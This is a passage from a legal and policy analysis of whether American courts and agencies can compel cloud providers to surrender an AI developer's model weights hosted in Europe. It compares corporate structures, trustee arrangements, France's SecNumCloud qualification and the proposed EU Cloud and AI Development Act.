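The control test covers data in a company's possession, custody or control, and American courts disagree about what control means. Some require the company to have a legal right to obtain the data, while others accept the practical ability to obtain it, even without a right. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (Schwartz, 2018) points out that the CLOUD Act's wording resembles the federal rule on subpoenas, so judges can draw on decades of disputes over ordinary business records.

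*In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999) shows how much the choice of test can matter. A company seeking documents from the Swiss firm in the Coopers & Lybrand accounting network subpoenaed the American firm. The two firms shared a name and worked together, but neither owned the other. The Ninth Circuit required a legal right to the documents, found that the American firm had none, and let it withhold them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit's territory, but prosecutors can often apply for a warrant elsewhere. The warrant for Microsoft's Irish emails came from New York, where federal courts generally use the practical test.

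Judges look at how legally separate companies work together. In *Uniden v. Ericsson* (1998), a federal court in North Carolina considered whether the companies had common owners, shared directors or employees, and exchanged documents in the ordinary course of business. For a cloud group, the equivalents would be a single login system, engineers who maintain both companies' servers, and a head-office legal team that answers government requests for the whole group.

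Microsoft's Irish data centre would have met either test. A wholly owned subsidiary ran it, and one appeals judge noted that Microsoft employees in the United States could retrieve the emails without leaving their desks.

### Why control matters more than location

The German Interior Ministry asked the University of Cologne whether American authorities could still demand data if an American provider set up a subsidiary under German law and kept the servers in Germany. The university's legal opinion, *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage*, became public through a freedom-of-information request, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. The opinion concludes that control over the data matters more than its location, so a US court can order the parent to have its subsidiary hand over the data and can impose fines or criminal penalties for refusal.

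The Cologne opinion relies on two banking cases from the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York. In 1959, the court held that if a bank officer could have a branch's records sent to head office for any corporate purpose, the officer could also have them sent on for a government purpose. In 1968, a grand jury wanted records from a German branch of the same bank. The bank objected that it would be liable to its customer under German law, but the court ordered it to produce them, partly because it risked only a civil claim and not criminal punishment. Both cases involved branches, which are legally part of the bank. A subsidiary is a separate company, so the opinion adds the condition that the parent must be able to get the subsidiary to hand over the data.

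The opinion applies the same reasoning to section 702. Under its reading, the section will usually apply to a provider's foreign subsidiary, but it is less clear whether it applies to a covered company's parent or affiliates.

Schwartz, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that courts too often ignore how a cloud works. He distinguishes three cloud models and subdivides one by who can access the data.

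| Model | Where the data is | Who can read it | Likely effect on an American order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shard | In pieces that move between data centres worldwide | Provider's US staff | Provider can comply from the United States |
| Partial Data Localization | One country or region | Local and US staff | Provider can comply from the United States |
| Complete Data Localization | One country or region | Local staff only | Order still applies, but the provider has a better comity argument |
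| Data Trust | One country or region | Independent local trustee | Provider can deny control and refer the request to the trustee |

Google's network was Schwartz's example of a Data Shard cloud. In a 2017 case, only a legal team in the United States could retrieve users' files, and the judge worried that investigators would not know which country to ask for help. A developer that stores its weights in a fixed region avoids this problem. The provider then has a specific foreign law to cite, and prosecutors have a government they can approach under a treaty.

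Schwartz wrote soon after Congress passed the CLOUD Act, and he expected the Data Trust to offer the strongest protection. Microsoft was then the only company he knew of that offered one, and he acknowledges research support from Microsoft. His prediction follows from the wording of the control test, but no American court appears to have ruled on such a trust.

Some lawyers are less worried about foreign control, including Stefan Hessel, Christina Ziegler-Kiefer and Moritz Schneider, whose analysis, cited by Heise online, concludes that companies can still use Microsoft 365 lawfully. They argue that an abstract risk of American access does not make a provider unreliable without proof of systematic breaches of European law. Customers must still meet their own duties, including an impact assessment where the risk is high. The analysis agrees with the Karlsruhe procurement ruling and has the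 same limit, since a developer may lawfully choose a host that could later have to surrender the developer's weights.

### A local subsidiary

In Case A, the French developer's weights are in an American provider's Frankfurt region. Suppose a wholly owned German subsidiary runs the site and a warrant arrives at the parent's headquarters in Seattle. If engineers in Seattle administer the German servers, they can copy the weights and comply with the warrant without anyone at the subsidiary having to act.

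If only the subsidiary's staff can reach the file, the parent can get it only by instructing them. German company law makes this fairly easy when the subsidiary is a GmbH, the usual form of private limited company. Its managing directors must generally follow the owner's instructions, and the owner can normally dismiss them at any time. The parent therefore has both a legal right to the file and a practical means of getting it. The management board of an AG, or stock corporation, is more independent, although a parent can sign a separate agreement that lets it give the board binding instructions.

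Directors of either kind of company may refuse an instruction to break the law. They could cite the GDPR or Article 32 of the Data Act, and any directors who replaced them would have to obey the same rules. The subsidiary therefore gives someone in Europe a chance to object. But in an ordinary corporate group, the directors' careers, budgets and colleagues depend on the parent, and the parent's lawyers will usually have decided how to respond before the request reaches the subsidiary.

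### A subsidiary with European directors and staff

Amazon Web Services has tried to strengthen that point of resistance in its European Sovereign Cloud. Chavez reports that Amazon governs the service separately from its other regions, and that EU residents operate it now but Amazon plans to have only EU citizens do so.

The move from EU residents to EU citizens reduces the risk that a US court will obtain evidence directly from an engineer. An American engineer living in Berlin is an EU resident, but a US court can subpoena a US citizen abroad if it finds this necessary in the interest of justice. The court could therefore order the engineer to produce evidence without going through Amazon's European company. An engineer with both US and EU citizenship could still receive such an order.

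An order served on Amazon in Seattle would be hard to carry out if no one there could log in to the European servers. Amazon would have to ask the European directors for the weights, and they could refuse because European law forbade disclosure. Amazon could then tell the judge that it had tried to comply and failed. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers*, a Swiss company used a similar argument to keep its lawsuit from being dismissed.

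The prosecutor would answer that Amazon owns the company, designed the arrangement and supplies its software. A judge who applied the practical test might decide that Amazon could get the file if it tried harder, and fine it every day until it did. The outcome would then depend on whether the European staff kept refusing while their employer's owner paid the fines. This arrangement protects the file better than an ordinary subsidiary would, but nobody outside Amazon can easily judge how strong the protection is. In 2018, Schwartz classed Amazon's existing European regions as inaccessible from the United States, but he relied on the companies' own product pages, and a court would want to see the access permissions and logs.

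### A local trustee

From 2016, Microsoft offered a cloud in Frankfurt and Magdeburg, Germany, where T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled the customer data. Microsoft built the network and supplied the software, while T-Systems controlled the buildings, the access system and the encryption keys. Schwartz calls this separation "divisibility of control".

Microsoft could see customer data only for limited purposes, such as maintenance, and had to follow four steps:

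1. Microsoft asked T-Systems for access.
2. T-Systems checked the request.
3. T-Systems granted supervised access to a particular service for as long as the task needed.
4. T-Systems ended the access when the task was complete.

If a prosecutor had served Microsoft with a warrant, the company would have had encrypted data it could not read and a contract that barred it from asking T-Systems for more. Schwartz thinks Microsoft would have had a strong legal basis for referring the prosecutor to T-Systems, which would have answered under German law. The prosecutor could then have asked Germany for help under a treaty or tried to establish American jurisdiction over T-Systems.

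The maintenance procedure was the weakest part of the defence. A judge might have ordered Microsoft to request access and copy what it saw. But T-Systems supervised every session and could have refused a request that had no maintenance purpose, so Microsoft could not order access the way a parent company can instruct its own staff.

The design would suit model weights reasonably well, because the trustee would control access to the servers both while the model was running and while the file was in storage. But Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021, saying that its isolation limited the flexibility and consistency that customers wanted. An AI developer would run into such limits sooner than most customers, because it depends on recent processors and frequent software changes.

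### A local owner with licensed American software

Newer services have no American parent, as in Case B. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software. Orange and Capgemini founded Bleu in 2022 to offer Microsoft services on French infrastructure, according to cloudmagazin (2026). Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, provides the German federal administration with services based on Microsoft's Azure cloud. To qualify for SecNumCloud, the French services must also meet its ownership limits.

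Suppose a US court orders Microsoft to produce weights that a developer has stored with Bleu. Microsoft cannot instruct Bleu's directors as an owner could, and a software licence does not normally give the supplier a right to files that its customer stores for others, so the order should fail under the legal-right test. It should also fail under the practical test if Microsoft's staff cannot reach the servers. *Citric Acid* is a helpful precedent because a shared brand and a close working relationship did not amount to control in that case.

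The prosecutor could still obtain whatever the licensor already has, such as support tickets and diagnostic files. When a server fails, it may save the contents of its memory in a diagnostic file called a crash dump so that engineers can find the fault. If the server was running a model, the dump could include part of the weights in readable form. If the operator sends the dump to the licensor in the United States, the prosecutor can obtain it with an ordinary warrant. The operator can avoid this by analysing such files itself or by removing customer data before sending them.

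### Remote support and software updates

Under Chavez's test of whether an American company can reach the data, remote support is a more serious weakness than the licence. If the licensor's engineers can log in and copy files to diagnose a fault, a prosecutor could cite the 1959 banking ruling and argue that the engineers can copy the same files for the government. It is safer for the operator's staff to do this work while the licensor's engineers advise them and see only what they need to.

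Updates are another route to the weights, because the licensor's code runs on the machines that hold them in readable form, and an altered update could copy the file and send it out. It is unclear whether a US court could force a company to write such code. In 2016, a judge in California ordered Apple to create software to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the government dropped the case after it found another way in. That same year, a judge in New York refused to order Apple to help unlock a different phone. Section 702 requires providers to give the government all the help it needs for an acquisition, so officials with a surviving directive might have a stronger argument than prosecutors.

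A local operator has good defences against a harmful update if it controls the network. It can first test the update on machines without customer data, and it can block or slow traffic that leaves the site. The size of the weights is useful here, as RAND suggested it could be. If the operator limits the outgoing connection to 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte takes days instead of minutes:

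$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 9\ \text{days}$$

The limit would not suit every service, but a model's text answers need far less capacity than its weights.

An operator can reject a suspicious update, but it cannot reject all updates for long because known security flaws would accumulate. Cloudmagazin reports that Delos's co-founders have admitted that Delos could run independently of Microsoft for only a few months in a conflict. Because of this dependence, the threat of a cutoff order could make an operator more willing to accept the licensor's terms for access and support, although the order itself would not give the US government the weights.

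### European operators with American business

American courts can sometimes have jurisdiction over an operator even if it is European-owned. The Cologne opinion explains that a court must have jurisdiction over the company itself, which can be general or specific. General jurisdiction covers any claim against the company and requires very close ties to the place where the court sits. Specific jurisdiction covers only claims connected with the company's activities there.

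Owning an American subsidiary is not enough to give American courts general jurisdiction over a foreign parent. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a court in California could not hear a case against the German carmaker over events in Argentina, even though a subsidiary sold its cars in California. According to the opinion, an American branch of the parent company might be enough. A European host that wants American customers therefore has a reason to sell through a subsidiary rather than a branch.

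For specific jurisdiction, the opinion relies on *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*. The German company in that case had no American office, sent no staff to the United States and took payment in euros, but it did not block American customers from its website. The opinion attributes the ruling to the Supreme Court, but it came from the First Circuit, a regional appeals court whose rulings bind fewer judges. The case is therefore even weaker authority for an order about a French developer's weights.

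The owners of the new services have a lot to lose in the United States, where SAP, Capgemini and Thales do substantial business. Deutsche Telekom, whose subsidiary was the trustee for Microsoft's German cloud, controls T-Mobile US. Prosecutors might serve an order on one of the American subsidiaries and argue that it controls data held in Europe. That would be difficult under the legal-right test, because a subsidiary normally has no power to instruct its parent. The argument could be stronger under the practical test if staff in both countries used the same administrative system. The Canadian order to OVHcloud's local subsidiary shows that a court may also look past the corporate structure to reach a parent through its subsidiary. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping its American employees out of the system that stores European customers' files.

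A host with no business or assets in the United States faces much less risk. The Cologne opinion describes it as hard to imagine how the US government could enforce a section 702 directive against such a company.

### Takeovers

An American company may later want to buy the independent local host that a developer has chosen. In November 2025, for example, the American IT services company Kyndryl announced that it would acquire Solvinity, a Dutch company that runs the platform for DigiD, the login system for Dutch public services.

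The Dutch competition authority approved Kyndryl's acquisition of Solvinity in February 2026, but the government blocked it on 25 May under a separate law on foreign investment in telecommunications. It was the first prohibition under that law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Dutch Government Blocks Kyndryl’s Acquisition of Solvinity in First-Ever Telecom FDI Prohibition* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Dutch court rejects request to suspend prohibition* explains that the screening bureau feared American authorities could use US law to obtain sensitive information from Solvinity through Kyndryl. The bureau treated the change of ownership as a risk in itself, whereas the Karlsruhe court had allowed a public buyer to trust a subsidiary's promise.

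Solvinity and its majority shareholder objected to the ban. In July, a Rotterdam court refused to suspend it but told the government to consider whether a milder measure would be enough. Kyndryl dropped its takeover bid in August (DutchNews, *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity*, 2026). On 13 October, the government announced that it had investigated further and again found a threat to the public interest (1848.nl, *Afronding bezwaarprocedure voorgenomen overname van Solvinity*, 2026).

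The ban stopped an American company from taking over Solvinity, but Solvinity already had a non-EU majority owner. Prompers and Coleman note that the British private equity firm Vitruvian had held a majority stake since 2014, before the Netherlands introduced its investment-screening laws. Customers concerned about foreign jurisdiction therefore need to check who owns a host today as well as who might buy it.

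A private AI developer can't count on similar government intervention. The Dutch government had a strong reason to intervene because millions of people use DigiD. DutchNews reports that the tender to replace the current contract, which ends in August 2028, will also use defence and security rules that can exclude bidders from countries whose laws could force access to Dutch data. A host with mainly commercial customers might be sold without much political interest.

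A developer has time to move its weights before a takeover closes, because a takeover usually takes months and the move can take minutes. More than six months passed between Kyndryl's announcement and the ban. If the contract required early notice of a sale and deletion of every copy and backup before the sale closed, the developer could leave while the host was still independent.

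## Certificates that promise immunity from foreign law

A developer can rarely inspect a host's share register, access permissions and maintenance contracts, so it may rely on a certificate from someone who has. Most cloud certificates cover hackers, careless staff and equipment failure. A provider can hold several of them and still have to obey orders from its home government. France's SecNumCloud qualification also examines whether a non-EU government could reach the data through the provider's owners, staff or suppliers.

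### Certificates that test security

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Auditors check that a company has identified its risks, chosen controls for them and put someone in charge. SOC 2 is an American reporting format in which an accounting firm examines a provider's controls on a single date or over several months. Neither limits which governments may give the provider orders. An auditor might confirm, for example, that only authorised administrators can open a customer's storage account. An administrator who copies a developer's weights to comply with a warrant is authorised, so the provider could hand over the file and still pass its next audit.

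Germany's C5 catalogue, from the Federal Office for Information Security, comes closer to addressing the problem. Its 2020 edition requires providers to disclose their jurisdiction and data locations, have lawyers check government demands, and tell customers about those demands where the law allows. These disclosures can help a developer find out how exposed a host is to foreign law, but a heavily exposed host can still pass, and the large American providers all hold C5 attestations.

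Rules on storage location have a similar limit. France's HDS certification for health data hosts requires storage in the European Economic Area and documented safeguards if anyone can access the data from elsewhere. Delsol Avocats' *The Lecornu Circular Of 5 February 2026 Reaffirms The Requirement For SecNumCloud* (2026) points out that HDS has no rules on immunity from foreign law, so an HDS-certified host does not automatically meet SecNumCloud's standards.

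### What SecNumCloud 3.2 requires

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, runs SecNumCloud. It added most of the protections against non-EU law in version 3.2, in March 2022. The rulebook, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), follows the structure of ISO 27001 but warns that the two are not equivalent. These are the clauses that matter most for compelled access:

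| Subject | Requirement | Effect on a foreign order |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state | The operator has no headquarters outside the EU |
| Ownership | Non-EU companies may hold at most 24% of capital or votes each and 39% together, with no veto and no power to appoint most of the board | No foreign parent can instruct the directors |
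| Location | Provider stores and processes data in the EU, and administers the service from there | Administrators work outside the foreign court's territory |
| Suppliers | A non-EU supplier, or one under non-EU control, must have no technical means of obtaining the data | A foreign licensor has no file to produce |
| Outgoing data | Provider can inspect billing records, logs and similar files, and remove confidential data before they leave | Readable weights stay out of fault reports |
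| Changes | Provider tells customers within a month about any change that could affect these protections | Customers learn of a takeover |

The ownership limits are strict. If an American company held 24% of a French host and a British fund held 15%, no other non-EU company could buy a share. Solvinity, the company whose takeover the Dutch government blocked, would have exceeded them even before the American bid because a British firm already owned most of it.

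The supplier clause is more important in Case B, where a French-controlled operator runs American software. Under the practical version of the control test, an American judge asks whether the licensor could obtain the file, and ANSSI requires that the licensor be unable to do so. The clause also covers technical data, such as logs, access settings and administrators' identities, which could help someone break in.

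A technician who has not passed the required background checks may do maintenance remotely, but must connect through a secure gateway while a vetted person watches in real time and can block each action. The provider logs the session and withdraws access afterward. Customer support may come from outside the EU, but support staff have no access to customers' data by default. The location clause covers where administrators work but does not mention citizenship, so an American engineer in Paris could still receive a subpoena from a US court.

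A provider must undergo an independent evaluation to obtain the qualification. LSTI, one of the evaluation bodies, says its auditors work through a list of minimum checks and send their findings to ANSSI, which makes the decision. The provider must then follow a three-year audit programme, with at least one audit a year by a firm that ANSSI has qualified. The programme includes attempts to break into administrators' interfaces and checks on the configuration of a sample of machines. A major change to the service requires another independent review.

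### How S3NS handles Google's software

S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's cloud software, is the best example of Case B. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (17 December 2025) covers rented infrastructure, application platforms and tools for running containers (packaged applications). The decision, valid for three years, states that the service offers protection from non-EU law.

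In Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, the company describes how it divides the work. Google provides the technology, while S3NS, with nearly 200 employees in France, runs the data centres and decides who can access the data. S3NS can also read Google's source code. Each update goes through these steps:

1. S3NS intercepts the update and sends it to a quarantine environment that contains no customer data.
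2. Automated tools take apart each compiled program file and check it against security criteria.
3. S3NS runs the new version and compares its behaviour with that of the previous one.
4. S3NS decides whether to install the update on the machines that customers use.

This procedure guards against an altered update that could copy a developer's weights and send them out. It would probably catch a crude change, such as a program that suddenly contacts an unknown address, but a hidden flaw would be harder to find. S3NS receives about five million updated components a year, so its engineers can look closely at only a tiny fraction. Google also knows the software far better than its inspectors do, and could in principle disguise an exploitable weakness as an ordinary programming mistake.

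Controls on outgoing data are a second defence, but the SecNumCloud clause mainly covers the provider's own files, such as bills and incident logs. A deployed model also sends answers to users over the developer's connection. The developer itself would have to limit that traffic, for instance by capping its speed.

If an American court ordered Google to produce a French developer's weights from S3NS, the order should fail under both versions of the control test. Google can own no more than 24% of S3NS, cannot veto its decisions and, if the evaluation was right, has no way to obtain the weights. The government would have to force Google to sabotage its own product, which American law may not allow, and S3NS could still block the change.

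### What ANSSI does not guarantee

ANSSI is more cautious about SecNumCloud than many who cite it. Its rulebook states that the qualification gives no strong technical guarantee against access by the provider, only contractual commitments. Customers who want technical protection from the provider must encrypt their data and control the encryption themselves. The rulebook also warns against treating virtualisation, the usual way of dividing one machine among several customers, as equivalent to physical separation.

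The provider must also list in writing the risks that remain because of non-EU laws designed to collect customers' data without their consent, which suggests that qualified services are not completely immune. Customers can ask for the provider's assessment of their exposure to such laws, and a developer should do so before uploading its weights.

The French government has described the protection more boldly, saying in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that using a qualified service ensures confidentiality and provides that operators are not subject to extraterritorial laws. That overstates what ANSSI can establish, since each foreign court decides for itself whether it has jurisdiction over a company. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary inquiry in 2026 that he often says he distrusts the word "sovereignty", according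 to the Assemblée nationale transcript.

The qualification also protects only against law from outside the EU. A French court can still order S3NS to produce a customer's files, and an authority in another member state can send it a European Production Order. That may suit a French developer, which is already subject to those authorities. A Japanese developer that moved its weights from an American cloud to S3NS would replace exposure to American authorities with exposure to European ones.

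A customer must also check that the service it buys is qualified, because ANSSI allows qualified providers to sell other services without the qualification. ANSSI advises customers to have the contract state that their service is covered. The contract must let the customer leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification.

### France's 2026 rules for state data

France now requires SecNumCloud for some government data. A law of May 2024, known as SREN, already required state bodies that put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud to choose one with protection against access by non-EU authorities. The government specified how to comply in three steps in 2026:

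- On 5 February, a circular from Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu told administrations to use SecNumCloud services for such data, including health data. It ranked digital sovereignty second among the goals of digital purchasing, after operational performance.
- On 14 April, a decree put the relevant article of the law into effect.
- In August, an order made version 3.2 mandatory for the state's most sensitive data in commercial clouds, as Boero (2026), in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données*, reports.

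In 2020, the Council of State allowed the Health Data Hub to continue storing its data with Microsoft, but the Hub must move to a qualified host by the end of 2026.

The requirement applies only to particularly sensitive data, such as data that contains legally protected secrets or that the state needs for essential tasks. A breach of the data must also be likely to harm public order, public security, health, life or intellectual property. According to an Assemblée nationale hearing, the French Court of Auditors found that the government had no shared method for identifying such data and recommended that ministries map it.

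The mention of intellectual property could bring some model weights under the law. If a ministry trained a model on confidential files, the weights might meet both criteria. A private laboratory's weights would normally fall outside the law, which covers data that the state holds or commissions. The laboratory can still choose a qualified host, and more hosts are qualifying. OVHcloud's public cloud and Numspot's infrastructure service qualified in September, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026). Free Pro's private cloud qualified later, by the start of December, according to Ducellier's *Le cloud privé de Free Pro obtient la qualification SecNumCloud 3.2* (2026).

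### The dispute over the EU cloud scheme

The EU has tried for years to create a common security certificate for cloud services, called the EUCS. Early drafts included immunity criteria for the highest level, similar to SecNumCloud's. France wanted them, but American providers and several member states objected. The drafters removed the criteria in 2024.

In *Cloud* (2024), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, criticised the removal of the immunity criteria from the draft EU certificate. It accepted that the risk of foreign access was generally limited, especially for less sensitive data held by a provider from a country with an adequacy decision. But it wanted large health databases, criminal records and data about children to stay with hosts subject only to European law. Under the revised draft, hosts could not use even the highest level of the certificate to prove that they met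 this condition. The CNIL asked for the criteria to return as an option, so that customers with less sensitive data could ignore them.

In the explanatory memorandum for its Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission eventually concluded from the EUCS work that cybersecurity must be distinguished from sovereignty. The EUCS, which the EU still has not adopted, would test technical security, while another set of rules would deal with foreign control.

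The Commission had already tried this approach in its own purchasing. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025 for a cloud tender, grades a service from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives. Bids that reach the minimum grade on every objective then receive a weighted score, in which legal and jurisdictional matters count for 10% and the supply chain for 20%. A bid that meets the minimums can therefore offset some extra exposure to foreign law with a good supply chain. Because the framework is a buyer's scoring method, a high score is weaker evidence of immunity than a pass on a fixed list of conditions.

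### The four levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for services sold to public bodies. The *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the conditions for these levels.

| Level | Main requirements | Assessment | Can a US-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
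| 1 | Provider established in the EU; infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Provider's own statement, which a national authority reviews unless the provider is a small or medium-sized firm | Yes |
| 2 | Staff and technical support also in the EU; foreign-owned providers prove that they prevent foreign access and disruption | Independent audit, then a national authority | Yes, with safeguards |
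| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no control from outside the EU | Same as level 2 | Only if the Commission approves the United States |
| 4 | Higher security certificate; no outside control of the service's software | Same as level 2 | No |

Level 1 offers little protection against compelled access. An American company's European subsidiary can meet the establishment test. Customer data must stay in the EU unless the buyer requires otherwise, but the provider does not have to show that it can keep the data from its parent company's government. A foreign-owned provider must at least guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule.

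Level 2 would apply to Case A, where the weights sit in an American provider's Frankfurt region. It requires a foreign-owned provider to demonstrate legal, technical and organisational measures that ensure access by a third country "is prevented". If auditors took that condition literally, an ordinary American cloud region could not meet it, because engineers at headquarters can often copy the weights and a court can order them to. A service that only European staff could access would have a stronger case, and one that held only encrypted files without the keys would have a stronger case still. If auditors instead accepted a promise to contest orders, level 2 would certify a protection that the provider could not deliver. For most developers, how auditors read this condition matters more than the difference between levels 3 and 4.

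American-owned providers could reach level 3 only if the Commission formally approved their country. The country would need an adequacy decision and an open cloud market, and would have to give EU providers equivalent access to public contracts. It must also have no measures that:

- let it control a provider in a way that conflicts with the Data Act's rules on foreign access to non-personal data;
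- force a provider to disrupt its service or apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise;
- obstruct the supply of state-of-the-art technology.

The United States has an adequacy decision, though Latombe's appeal against it is pending. The country would struggle to meet the other conditions. Section 702 directives are hard to reconcile with the Data Act, and so would be any similar power Congress might adopt to replace them. American sanctions law can force companies to stop serving customers abroad. The Commission could interpret the conditions generously for political reasons, but it would have to suspend, amend or repeal the approval if the country stopped meeting them.

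S3NS could plausibly meet level 3, which permits foreign software if the provider blocks harmful remote features, has the security-relevant parts audited and prepares a plan for replacing them. Its heavy dependence on Google could count against it, because auditors would also consider whether commercial ties let an outsider influence the provider's strategic decisions. S3NS would probably fail level 4 because Google effectively controls the software it uses. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that a level 4 provider must show that no third country, and no entity based in one, has effective control over how its software is designed, developed or maintained.

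For levels 2 to 4, a provider pays for an independent audit and submits it to the national authority in the country where it has its main establishment. The authority has 60 days to assess the evidence, and other member states then have 60 days to object. If the authority rejects an objection, the state that made it can ask the Commission for a binding decision. This lets France challenge a lenient Irish decision, which the Data Act does not clearly allow. An auditor reviews the provider's compliance each year.

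A customer could claim compensation from a provider that broke the rules, but a private developer might struggle to use this right because the annex on audit evidence defines a customer as a public body.

Public bodies would have to buy at least level 1, and those whose work protects public order would need level 2, 3 or 4, depending on a risk assessment. They could make exceptions if no suitable service existed or the cost was disproportionate. Private companies would face no such duty at first, but the Commission could later require those in critical sectors, such as energy and banking, to carry out impact assessments and take protective measures.

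The European Commission's proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council must agree on the text under the ordinary legislative procedure, according to Parliament's summary. A parliamentary briefing still listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. The Commission's budget plan assumes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030, so a developer choosing a host today cannot rely on these labels.

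### Whether the rules cover weights and AI chips

SecNumCloud avoids the difficulty of classifying weights under the American Stored Communications Act. Its supplier clause covers any data that customers entrust to the provider, which clearly includes an uploaded weights file. If a developer trains the model on rented machines, the weights are created there rather than uploaded, but the rulebook's contract terms also reserve to customers the data they generate. The EU proposal's audit guidance similarly includes data that customers produce by using the service.

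A more practical problem is whether the qualification covers AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large models. A qualification applies only to the services that the provider submitted for evaluation. S3NS's covers more than 20 services, but Thales describes managed AI services as a future addition. A developer could instead install its own model on rented infrastructure, if the qualified services include machines with suitable accelerators. If it keeps the weights in qualified storage but runs the model on accelerators outside the qualified service, the qualification does not protect the readable copy of the weights in memory.

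The Cloud and AI Development Act's criteria exclude hardware, so they do not prevent a level 4 provider from using American chips. They do cover software, however, and Nvidia's processors depend on drivers and programming tools that Nvidia develops and maintains. If auditors counted these as components of the service, a level 4 cloud could not use the chips that most developers rely on. A narrower reading would allow the chips, but an American company could then still change code that runs close to readable weights. The Commission will probably have to settle this in guidance or amend the criteria.

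### An American order against a certified host

A SecNumCloud qualification is a French administrative decision, and no American law requires a judge to follow it. It also describes the service only at the time of the evaluation. An engineer might gain a new permission the following week, or a shareholder might sell to an American buyer. Copying the weights takes minutes, but the provider has a month to tell its customers about a sale.

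The qualification could still serve as evidence in an American court. If a judge ordered Google to produce weights from S3NS, Google could cite ANSSI's decision to show that it had no technical means of obtaining them. Because outside evaluators have tested that claim, the decision should be more persuasive than a provider's description of its own product. The prosecutor could answer that the evaluators checked only samples and that the system had since changed. Recent audit reports and access logs would help Google respond to those objections.

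The SecNumCloud qualification would help much less if the order went to S3NS, which runs the machines. ANSSI does not certify that S3NS cannot read the data on them. The dispute would be about whether an American court had jurisdiction over S3NS or could put pressure on its parent, Thales, through Thales's American business. SecNumCloud's seat and ownership rules do not prohibit a qualified host or its parent from having American customers, branches or subsidiaries.

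SecNumCloud's rules on foreign ownership do not prevent orders like the one Ontario issued to OVHcloud's subsidiary. From level 2 upwards, the Cloud and AI Development Act would require EU providers to separate themselves legally, technically and organisationally from their subsidiaries abroad. That separation could stop a subsidiary from fetching a customer's weights, but a foreign court that claimed authority over the parent could still fine the parent for refusing to comply.

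Public records are a poor guide to how well certified services resist such orders, because gag orders and classified directives keep many demands secret. If no disclosure is publicly known, the protection may work, no government may have tried to compel one, or the orders may still be sealed.

### Objections to immunity requirements

Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê argued in *Data Nationalism* (2015) that keeping data out of the United States does not keep it away from American intelligence agencies, which face fewer legal limits when they spy abroad. By this reasoning, officials who cannot get a developer's weights through a provider may try to steal them, and the developer would lose the safeguards of a legal process. The objection is sound for intelligence agencies, but prosecutors cannot normally break into a French data centre to collect evidence. Hacking also costs more than serving an order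 and may fail. SecNumCloud partly answers the objection because it tests security as well as ownership. Without such tests, a developer could be worse off with a weakly defended local host than with a well-defended American one.

Other critics say these rules exclude foreign competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce made this complaint about the immunity criteria in the draft EU cloud scheme, and several mostly non-EU organisations have called the new Act discriminatory. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, argues that full insulation is not realistically available for the cloud and AI services that matter most. It cites the Commission's estimate that only about 10% of public-sector uses would need the highest levels, but expects that share to grow and the pressure to spread to private markets.

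Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* argues that the proposal ties requirements to risk and public purchasing instead of excluding foreign providers outright. That is true of levels 1 and 2, but level 4 excludes them completely, and exclusion at level 3 depends on a Commission decision. The CNIL adds that the dominant American providers benefited from FedRAMP, their own government's certification programme, when they sold to public buyers at home. This may answer a complaint about fairness, but it does not give European customers more computing power. According to the Commission, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, so a developer that accepts only hosts immune from foreign law may wait longer or pay more for accelerators.

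Chavez's test is whether an American company can reach the data, whoever owns the host. A French-owned operator would fail if it gave its American supplier an administrator's login, while an American-owned service might pass in practice if it held only files it could not decrypt. Ownership is therefore an imperfect substitute for access, but it still matters because an owner can order a change to access permissions, which can be made in an afternoon. SecNumCloud tests both ownership and access. Its supplier clause would disqualify the French operator in this example, and its ownership limits would still exclude the American service, however good its encryption.

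Some French critics think the rules are too lenient. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament described S3NS and Bleu as French in appearance but dependent on American technology, and warned that certifying them could hold back a truly sovereign cloud. That dependence exposes data to compelled access only if the supplier can use it to reach the data, which ANSSI's evaluation is meant to rule out. It matters more if the supplier is ordered to stop supporting the provider. Under SecNumCloud, a qualified provider must be able to keep its service running with its own skills or with help from at least two other companies, but S3NS would eventually need a replacement for Google's security updates.

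## What cloud contracts can promise

A cloud contract binds only the provider and the customer, so a provider cannot cite it as a defence for refusing a court's warrant for the customer's weights. Standard terms make an exception for such orders. Amazon Web Services, for example, promises in its customer agreement not to disclose a customer's content to any government except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. A provider that obeys a valid American warrant therefore does not breach such an agreement, even if the customer is French and the weights were stored in Frankfurt.

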